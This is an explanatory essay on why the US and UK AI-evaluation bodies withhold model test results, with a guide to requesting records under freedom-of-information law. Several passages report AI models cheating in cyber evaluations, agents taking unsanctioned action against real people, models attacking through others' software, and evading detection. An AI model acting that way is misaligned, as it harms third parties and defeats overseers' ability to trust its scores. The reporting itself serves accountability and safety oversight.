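After the report on o1, CAISI's reports were all about Chinese models. In the first, published in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST announced it with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". Lutnick might have been less keen to publish the opposite result.

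In December, CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, and it was heavily censored in Chinese. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

The last report before the order to stop came out on May 1, 2026. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

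Four days later NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then CAISI had published five reports on particular models, including the two joint ones. NIST's figure seems to cover only work done under agreements with developers. If so, it excludes the three reports on Chinese models, and only two of the evaluations it counts have a public report. If it includes those three, more than 30 evaluations still have no public report. Some of the evaluations may be repeat tests of the same model, so CAISI may have tested fewer than 40 models.

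The order in June therefore did not end a series of reports on American models, since CAISI had not published one for eighteen months.

### The order to stop

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's article on the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, and CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

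According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That is the only reason anyone has reported, and it did not come from an official speaking on the record. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that numerous agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

The instruction may reflect bureaucratic rivalry as well as the security concern. The Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought the order duplicated CAISI's work. The administration has not published the instruction, so outsiders can't check its wording, its exceptions or when the pause is supposed to end.

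The first objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, he asked them to "allow its research to be published" as far as possible. Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had steered American businesses away from unsafe products.

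### Two reports after the order

Two more reports on Chinese models appeared within a month of Budd's letter. There is no evidence that the letter caused this.

CAISI published the first, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on July 17. It is 21 pages long and describes each test. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber tests it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It also resisted hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open-weight models. So CAISI was willing to publish findings about Chinese AI that the US government would not welcome.

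CAISI wrote the other report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with UK AISI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to make it available for download by July 27. The report came out on July 23, in time to warn people before then.

The assessment relies mainly on two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

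The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes acknowledged that the network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate way in, and that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The results therefore show that the model can break into a small, badly defended network, but not that it could break into a well-defended one.

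Publication also lets outsiders find discrepancies to ask about. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report a week later. The gap is small and may come from different settings, but outsiders would not have noticed it if CAISI had published only one report.

### Do the exceptions show a pattern?

Both July reports are about Chinese models that were already on the market when the reports appeared. Neither developer had an agreement with CAISI that might have required confidentiality, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Officials may allow CAISI to embarrass only foreign companies, but the two reports are also consistent with a rule that CAISI can publish results only for released models, or only for models tested without a confidentiality agreement. A CAISI report on an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss,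 would be strong evidence against the first explanation.

In July, CAISI published some scores for American models for comparison. Its GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%, with some of their safeguards switched off. Mythos's abilities had reportedly worried officials five weeks earlier. Whatever the order forbids, it evidently allows some cyber scores for powerful American models to be published. Anyone compiling a record should therefore check the reports' comparison columns as well as their titles.

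The two July reports on Chinese models also lack censorship results like those for Kimi K2 Thinking, although under the administration's own AI plan CAISI is supposed to study Chinese models for propaganda and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick about this in an August 13 letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Khanna treats the missing results as part of the trouble at CAISI. But the DeepSeek report of May 1 has no censorship results either, so the June order can't be the whole explanation. CAISI may have withheld the results or stopped running the test.

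Khanna also asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed the pages on its agreements, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by September 1. Neither he nor Budd asked for a list of the 40-odd evaluations, though a list would have been harder to refuse than a full report. In a list, CAISI could name the models already on the market and give only a number for the others.

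In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. CAISI was still publishing in July, but the report seems right about the months since. In late November the only news item on the center's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was GLM-5.2. The page did not list the later Kimi K3 report, so it is a poor place to start a search.

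### AISI published more

AISI, by contrast, published more in 2026 than in 2025. Its list has 33 posts for all of 2025 and 41 for 2026 up to October 26. That increase means little by itself, because many of the posts are about grants, partnerships and software. The number of reports on named models is a better measure. AISI published two in 2024, one in 2025 and five in 2026.

AISI's detailed evaluations were still scarce in February 2026, when Raconteur contrasted the two available with the 22 anonymized models AISI had tested. All 22 were vulnerable to jailbreaks. A hospital choosing a model can learn from this to be careful with all of them, but not which one is most vulnerable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also gives anonymized results, pooled from two years of evaluations.

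The five newer reports also leave a gap, because none is mainly about biology or chemistry, which the 2024 reports partly covered and which are still among AISI's priorities. Four are about cyber ability, and the fifth, on GPT-6 Astra, is about whether the model carries out software attacks that nobody authorized. AISI's blog has no assessment of how well Mythos Preview can help with a biological weapon.

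AISI also reported problems with its own work. On July 21 it said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to doubt some earlier scores. It then disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. On October 1 it described the security changes it had made and the work still to do, and on October 23 it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software. These posts come closer than any model score to what Bovens means by accountability, because in them AISI explained its own conduct.

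AISI has a larger budget than CAISI and, according to Transformer, more than three times the staff, which explains part of the difference between the two evaluators. But CAISI's small staff doesn't explain why it could write 21 pages about GLM-5.2 and nothing comparable about an American model.

### Findings, methods and rules

When a test is called secret, the evaluator may be withholding its findings, its methods or the rules of the review. The findings are the results for a particular model. The methods include the test tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. The rules cover which models the government reviews, who decides and what happens afterwards. An evaluator can publish any of these without the others, so a record should have a column for each.

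CAISI has been fairly open about its methods while withholding most of its findings. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, for example, introduces a report on making test results statistically sound. In its DeepSeek V4 report CAISI also explained how it combines scores. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

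pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as good. A specialist can check this reasoning and object to it, for instance because CAISI gives equal weight to mathematics and hacking.

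An evaluator can also describe a test's method without revealing its contents. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI said its private cyber safeguards test consists of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and that it tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model. It did not publish the requests, so developers can't train on them, but critics can still question whether 30 requests are enough.

The executive order's classified cyber benchmark is much more secret. Even its thresholds are classified, according to Constantin. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complains that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of benchmarks it can't see. Her complaint is right about the classified benchmarks but goes too far for CAISI's published tests.

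### The unpublished rules

The government has withheld the review framework, which contains the rules, since August. It has the least obvious excuse for secrecy here because the text is unclassified. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The AI Now Institute's account of the meeting that followed also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details.

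More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argues that this strengthens the biggest labs while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says.

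The complaint seems fair. A small company that can't read the rules doesn't know whether its next model might be covered, so it can't plan for a 30-day review, while its larger competitors can. Officials had good reason to consult the largest labs on a draft, because those labs build the models most likely to need review, but that doesn't justify keeping the finished text from everyone else.

In October two Democratic senators asked the administration about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). By early November the administration had declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

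The people responsible then changed. Cairncross's departure became public on November 19 (Otto, 2026, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*). Four days later, news broke that Jay Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, would run the cyber office temporarily, in addition to his intelligence and AI duties. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports that Kirsten Davies is seeking Senate confirmation as the permanent director. Senators can use her confirmation to ask whether she would publish the framework and let CAISI resume its reports.

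## Testing the reasons given for withholding results

Whoever runs the American review framework next will have to decide what the public may read, and "national security" is too vague to guide that decision. Officials who use the phrase may be worried about any of six things: helping attackers, revealing unfixed software flaws, spoiling their own tests, giving away developers' trade secrets, showing rival states what they know, or losing access to the next model.

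All six are good reasons for withholding something. The usual mistake is to take a reason that fits two pages of a report and apply it to the other fifty. Anyone seeking the results can catch this by asking which pages the reason covers, when it expires and what evidence supports it, and then requesting the pages it doesn't cover. The reasons overlap only partly with the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, so an evaluator can be legally entitled to withhold a page without having a good reason to.

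### Details that would help an attacker

Some findings amount to instructions, such as working attack code, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or a model's correct advice on a failed step in growing a pathogen. Hardly anyone thinks an evaluator should publish these while they still work.

The reasons for withholding results remain valid for very different lengths of time. Anthropic trained a filter against the reported Fable jailbreak within weeks, and a blocked prompt is of little use to anyone. Nobody can patch a biological weakness the way a developer patches software, so a model's accurate answer about a pathogen may have to stay secret for decades.

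Even AISI doesn't treat this reason as absolute. In February 2026 it published a post about an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Presumably it judged that the post would help developers more than criminals. It had also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, on how far the software industry's practices for disclosing flaws could apply to AI safeguards.

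Publishing methods may also be getting riskier, because coding agents can increasingly fill in what an author leaves out. In October, AISI tested whether they could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that they can, a description that was harmless in 2024 may now give someone most of what they need to reproduce the method. Evaluators should therefore review their rules on publishing methods from time to time.

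Knowing that a model succeeded in every attempt helps an attacker choose a model but not carry out an attack, and developers' own announcements already help with that choice. Private evaluators also publish such figures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evading detection. The second figure is useful mainly to defenders, because it suggests that monitoring is still worth paying for.

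### Unpatched software flaws

AI models now find "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers don't know about. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra found some before its release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with finding thousands. Anthropic gave participating software companies access to the model so they could find and fix such bugs, according to the same article. An evaluator testing a model like this can end up with a list of flaws that could be used to break into other people's computers.

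The details should stay secret until the makers have released a fix and users have had a fair chance to install it. A recent case involving EDK II, open-source code that many manufacturers use in the software that starts a server, shows how long that can take. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), Google's AI system found a serious flaw in May, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September. The project adopted a fix on October 15, and one large manufacturer's updates date from mid-November, about six months after Google's discovery.

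So the case supports secrecy lasting months. It also shows how little one organization's silence can achieve. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently. Somebody else with a good model could have found it too. The flaw then leaked. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) found public exploit code but no reported attacks. On November 30 Anthropic explained the flaw in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), although it expected the fix to take months to reach machines in use. Evidently Anthropic did not think the flaw had to stay secret until every server was safe, and after the leak there was less to protect.

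None of this justifies hiding that a model finds such flaws, how many it found, how serious they were, or whether the makers know. An evaluator can publish this information immediately and update it. If the number of unfixed flaws never falls, somebody should ask why.

### Test questions that lose their value

Developers might train their models on the questions, which is a reason to withhold the tasks, answers, marking schemes and detailed design of a simulated network while the evaluator is still using them.

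The evidence is indirect. ExploitBench, the test built on real browser flaws, was still hard in July, when Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's evaluation. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a software company's blog, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have seen the old answers, since people have had longer to write about older flaws, but the newer flaws may also just be harder. The figures show that a test can quickly stop being useful.

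AISI's hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, became too easy sooner. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but OpenAI's models solved it at the first attempt. Secrecy has no benefit once a test is too easy for models, but it still makes sense for Zero Energy for now because AISI plans an improved version and wants to try other companies' models on the network. Once AISI retires the test, this reason for secrecy will no longer apply, and AISI could publish all of it if nothing in it would help an attacker.

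Until then an evaluator can publish the number and type of tasks, the scoring rule and a few samples. It should also say whose interests it is protecting by withholding the rest. SpecterOps, the American security firm that helped build Zero Energy, sells ready-made networks for testing AI. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company. There is no sign that this affected what AISI published, but a contractor with a product to sell has its own reasons to keep the design private that have nothing to do with the validity of the test.

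### Developers' trade secrets

Evaluators see information that competitors would pay for, such as unreleased models, launch dates and how safeguards work. Launch plans are secret only until launch, but training methods and safeguard designs may stay valuable for years. Outsiders seldom need those methods and designs to judge whether the evaluator did its job.

However, developers often publish test results themselves. OpenAI has announced that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that publishes this can't plausibly call an evaluator's figure for the same thing a trade secret. A bad figure may cost the company sales, but losing customers because of an accurate report is different from having a trade secret stolen.

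The evaluator can ask the developer to mark the specific passages it considers secret and explain what harm publishing each one would cause. Ideally, the developer marks categories of information before it sees the results, so that it can't decide what counts as a trade secret based on which results were bad. Anyone can then check whether the developer has already published the same kind of information in its system cards or announcements.

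### What rival states might learn

A foreign intelligence service could learn from a test report what a model can do and what the evaluator's government knows. Once a model is on sale, the service can usually test it itself, so keeping the scores secret achieves little. The case for secrecy is stronger before release, because a rival may learn from the scores which model is worth stealing.

The government's own knowledge can stay sensitive for much longer. An evaluator's risk modelling may include intelligence about who is planning an attack, and a list of dangers the evaluator can't yet test for would show where defenses are weak. This material probably needs a review every few years instead of a fixed release date.

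The two governments' own conduct suggests they don't think every score falls into this category. NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, alongside scores for leading American models. Beijing could see from these scores quite precisely how far ahead the Americans believed they were. Officials may reply that publishing results on a rival's model embarrasses the rival, whereas publishing results on an American model helps the rival. That would be a political preference about which models to embarrass, and they would need to defend it with a different argument from the one about intelligence.

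This reason also can't justify withholding the rules of a review, because China learns nothing about a model from knowing when the 30 days begin.

### Zero Energy line by line

AISI published the results of its Zero Energy test on December 1, 2026. The report is a good worked example because it names an American company's models and concerns a dangerous ability, yet still contains a great deal of information.

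The network belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), it has separate parts for corporate, management and research systems, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research part. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave them only the objective. AISI had planted a way into the earlier simulation, which Mythos Preview completed in April. The new network has stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

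Reports seldom list what they omit. Readers can find omissions by working out what records the test must have produced and looking for each one. The third column below lists records inferred this way. Press accounts of the report don't mention the release of any of them.

| Subject | Published | Apparently held back | Reason that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Full transcripts of the runs | Help to attackers |
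| Time and cost | Medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra | Nothing obvious | None needed |
| Network | Purpose, general design, main defenses, who built and reviewed it | A working copy | Test still in use |
| Conditions | Safeguards off, no internet access, no human defenders, older software patches, one Windows protection off | Nothing obvious | None needed |
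| Setup error | What went wrong and what advantage it gave the models | Nothing obvious | None needed |
| Models' behavior | A general account: they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools | The tools themselves and any working code | Help to attackers; unpatched flaws, if there were any |
| Elicitation | Tokens (units of text) used, and an acknowledgment that better software or a bigger budget might improve the results | Exact prompts and settings | Test still in use |

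The risk of helping attackers and the need to preserve the test's value explain nearly all the decisions about what to publish and what to withhold. Concerns about trade secrets and rival states don't seem to have played much part, since AISI publicly reported that a particular American model could break into a hardened network for the price of a cheap flight.

The most reassuring item is AISI's disclosure of the setup error, which weakens its headline result. The error let the models reach internal systems that should have been closed to them at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began like an attacker who already had a foothold but no login details. Describing the error was safe because it existed only in an artificial network.

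The test conditions matter as much as the score. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's result, but they may both be right, because AISI's network had no staff watching for intruders and the models had a head start. The conditions also matter for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which OpenAI gives if a model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone, or can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help. AISI thinks its result supports the rating, but a skeptic could use AISI's published caveats to argue that Zero Energy doesn't count as a hardened target.

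Publication was also useful to defenders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience.

Some results are missing from the report because AISI had not done the tests. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it had not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy. A reader who can't tell whether an evaluator withheld a result or didn't run the test should ask, since the evaluator can answer that without revealing any result.

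In its published post, the AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have mistakenly linked to an internal draft of a blog post instead of to the NCSC. The file name suggests the draft dates from November 23. There is therefore probably a draft that people can request. Comparing drafts with the final text would show what AISI removed in the last week before publication, which is better evidence of its reasons than a later explanation.

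### The fear that companies will stop sharing models

Fear of losing access can be a reason to withhold any finding. If AISI publishes something that hurts a developer, the developer may refuse to hand over its next model, and then nobody in the British government can test that model before release. An evaluator learns more if it is discreet and keeps its access. On this argument, AISI should withhold the findings that developers would mind most.

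That conclusion is alarming, because the findings the public most needs are often the ones developers would least want published. The reason also applies indefinitely, since there is always another model coming.

The argument depends on whether developers retaliate. There is some evidence that they don't, at least not over the kind of findings AISI publishes. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. Despite this unfavorable finding, six weeks later OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from November 10 to 13, according to Constantin. OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17, and AISI waited until December 1 to publish its own result.

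This evidence is weaker than it looks because it includes only findings AISI chose to publish. AISI may have dropped or softened worse ones to keep OpenAI happy, and outsiders would not know. The Zero Energy result also supported a rating OpenAI had already given its own model. A better test would be a finding that contradicted a developer's public claim just before a launch.

### September 2026: the White House intervenes

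AISI did lose access in September, but not for the reason that the argument assumes.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second blow to AISI in a month. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

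A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official gave two other reasons: "they're American companies", and this had been policy for every new frontier model. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about policy, since the government doesn't publish the dates of its reviews.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, said that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented. The often-quoted figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Nobody has published the actual start and end dates, and for Anthropic's models the interruption began earlier. The November test of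 GPT-6.2 Astra confirms that access resumed, at least for OpenAI.

Nobody in these reports complained that AISI had published too much or failed to keep a secret. The White House could have made the same request if AISI had published nothing. Discretion may please developers, but it did not protect AISI from a government that wanted to test first. The official's explanation was about who should test first, and that concern would end once the Americans had finished. Any private worry in Washington about British leaks is speculation.

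The fear of losing access justifies giving developers a chance to correct errors, point out real secrets and ask for a delay until a model is released or a weakness is fixed, but it doesn't justify a veto over publication. AISI could publish these terms and offer the same ones to every developer. Developers could then object to the terms, but no single company could bargain for silence after seeing its results. AISI could also announce when a developer refuses access. This is evidently possible, since its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged in September that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

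### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

The September interruption came during a British debate about whether AISI should depend on goodwill at all. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI's delicate position in keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow louder.

Two parliamentary committees have called for stronger powers or noted their absence. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI safety law and a new oversight body with strong powers. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the British system, including "Lack of statutory powers for model access". Other gaps concerned independent verification of safety claims and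 a power to stop dangerous activity.

On December 6, Britain's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to their technology if it legislated alone.

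Reynolds has a point about Britain's bargaining power. Parliament can make a test a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it can't make an American company hand over a model it doesn't sell there. If the White House repeated its September request, a company subject to a British testing law could satisfy both governments only by launching later in Britain. British businesses, including those defending their networks against the same models, would have to wait for the model.

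But the voluntary system that Reynolds prefers did not secure access in September either. The European Union can already demand access to models, and the leading companies would probably not give up the British market over a similar rule. The EU's experience is only a rough guide, though, because its market is much larger. A British law would probably work best if it copied requirements that developers already meet elsewhere.

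### Would legal power end the need for confidentiality?

A legal power to demand models would address evaluators' fear of losing access, but not the other reasons for withholding results. Published attack code would be just as dangerous, and published test questions would be just as easy to train on.

Forcing companies to share their models might even increase secrecy in one respect. Companies can negotiate what happens to their information when they share models voluntarily, but if they are forced to, they will want legal protection instead. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the authorities that enforce it to respect trade secrets. A British law might well contain a similar duty, and cautious officials could interpret it broadly.

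Supporters of the voluntary system also argue that a good test needs more than a copy of the model. AISI depends on the developer for special versions and for engineers who answer questions when something breaks. A resentful company could comply with the law and still be no help. That is true, but a law can list the versions and assistance a developer must provide. It can't make the engineers enthusiastic, so an evaluator with legal powers would still need some goodwill, and would still be tempted to withhold results to keep it.

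The main benefit of compulsory access is that someone other than the developer could set the terms of publication. Parliament could require AISI to publish the main result of every test within a set time after a model's release, with listed exceptions. A developer could object to that rule, but it could not threaten to withdraw from testing unless it was prepared to leave the market. Without a publication rule, compulsory access would give AISI more information but no new obligation to disclose it.

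### Choosing what to release

The table below applies these reasons to the kinds of information an evaluator holds. Most reports contain several kinds, so the evaluator must split its documents by kind before using the table. Where an item fits two rows, the stricter one applies until its reason expires. The evaluator should write down its reason when it makes the decision, because a reason written after a journalist has asked is easy to tailor.

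The table will fail if the evaluator can withhold an awkward score by claiming it would help attackers. Such a claim can often be detected, for example when the developer has published the same kind of figure or the evaluator has published it about a foreign company's model. Officials sometimes answer that harmless facts become dangerous in combination. This can be true, but then they should be able to show an overseer with security clearance which facts combine and what an attacker would learn from them.

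| Information | Treatment | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the review, access terms and the policy on withholding | Full release | Before the first test under them |
| Number of tests and dangers covered | Full release | At regular intervals, counting unreleased models without naming them |
| Scores, attempts, costs and conditions for a released model | Full release | With the model's release or soon after |
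| Name and results of an unreleased model | Delayed release | Until release, or a fixed period if the developer abandons the model |
| Mistakes by the evaluator that affect a result | Full release | With the result, or as soon as the evaluator finds them |
| Software flaws | Delayed release | Until users have had time to install a fix; publish totals at once |
| Ways around safeguards | Delayed release | Until the developer blocks them; publish the number found and fixed |
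| Time, budget and general method of elicitation | Full release | With the scores |
| Test tasks, answers and exact prompts still in use | Cleared readers only | Until the evaluator retires the test, then review for dangerous content; publish samples meanwhile |
| Working attack code and dangerous biological or chemical answers | Cleared readers only | Regular review; possibly decades for biology |
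| Training methods and safeguard designs | Cleared readers only | While the developer can show specific harm from disclosure |
| Intelligence about likely attackers and gaps in defenses | Summary | Full version for cleared readers, with regular review |
| Refusals of access and changes requested by developers | Summary | After release; full correspondence for cleared readers |

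## Requesting the records under freedom-of-information law

Freedom-of-information law lets outsiders request records that an evaluator has not chosen to release. Officials who refuse must give a legal ground that a court or commissioner can check. Such a request is one of the few ways a private person can bring an evaluator before the kind of forum Bovens describes.

Freedom-of-information law gives people a right to existing records, but officials don't have to write new explanations. Asking whether a test was thorough will therefore probably get only a polite, vague reply. A request for the test plan is more useful because it may produce the plan, or at least a refusal that the requester can appeal.

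| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | NIST for CAISI's records; the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) for the review framework | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for AISI's records | The European Commission, for the AI Office's records |
| First reply due | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances | 20 working days, longer if officials are weighing the public interest | 15 working days, plus 15 in exceptional cases |
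| Challenge inside the body | Appeal, with at least 90 days to file | Internal review, normally requested within 40 working days | "Confirmatory application" within 15 working days |
| Challenge outside it | Federal district court | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court |

### Wording the request

On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests about the review framework to four federal agencies. The letters, collected in *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), are mostly a good model. Protect Democracy precisely identified the main document it wanted, the complete text of the framework that an administration official had said was finished by August 1, under a named executive order. On other subjects, it asked for "records identifying" the participating companies or the legal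 authority, which an agency could satisfy with a handful of documents. A request for all records about the framework might cover thousands of emails and give an agency a fair excuse for taking a year.

The letters also ask how each agency handled the request, including its search terms and the places it searched, so that a requester can check whether it looked in the right inboxes. If an agency withholds part of a document, the letters ask for the rest of it, along with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. They cap any fees at $100.

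Their weak point is a long passage asking for text messages, voicemails and meeting notes, which invites a slow search.

A request about the tests themselves could use wording like this:

- "A document sufficient to show the number of pre-deployment evaluations completed in each quarter since January 2025, and the dangers each covered."
- "The agreement in force on May 5, 2026 between CAISI and [developer] on access to models before release."
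- "The current written policy or guidance on which test findings staff may publish."
- "The test plan for [released model], as approved before testing began."

Asking for records "sufficient to show" a fact lets the agency send one table instead of every email behind it. It is safest to name a model that is already on sale and attach the announcement that the evaluator tested it, so that officials can't easily refuse to say whether the test took place. Sending a separate request for each subject also helps, because one sensitive document can delay everything else in the same request.

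### Asking an American agency

The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, but not Congress, the courts or the president's immediate staff, so people cannot use it to obtain a memo that exists only in the files of the president's own advisers. ONCD's *FOIA and Legal* page says that the office does not process requests for the White House Office, a separate body. This could matter if CAISI's officials do more of their work for the White House. Protect Democracy's complaint treats both ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy as agencies whose records people can request under the Act.

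Sending a request to the right address also matters. On August 17, the Office of Science and Technology Policy told Protect Democracy to deliver its request by other means. The group did so on August 25, and the response period restarted from that date.

Within the 20-day deadline, the agency must decide on the request, not just acknowledge it. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that the agency must at least say what it will release and what it will withhold. A requester with a "compelling need" can ask for faster treatment, and the agency must rule on that within ten calendar days. An organization that mainly informs the public can qualify by showing an urgent need to tell people about government activity.

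Agencies often miss these deadlines. The *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists 144 backlogged requests and only 13 new ones for the third quarter of the fiscal year. The government-wide backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Even an expedited request can face a wait of more than a year. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that the Justice Department granted expedited processing of its request for a legal memo about a jet from Qatar, then estimated a wait of 620 days.

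A requester who hears nothing by the deadline can sue without appealing first. The agency then has to justify each refusal to a judge, who can read the records in private. If the requester wins, the judge can order the government to pay the requester's legal costs.

### The American exemptions

**Exemption 1** covers information properly classified under an executive order. An authorized official must have decided that disclosure could damage national security and must be able to describe the damage. Judges can review the decision but usually defer to the agency's sworn statement, so a requester is more likely to show that officials broke the classification rules than to persuade a judge that the information is harmless.

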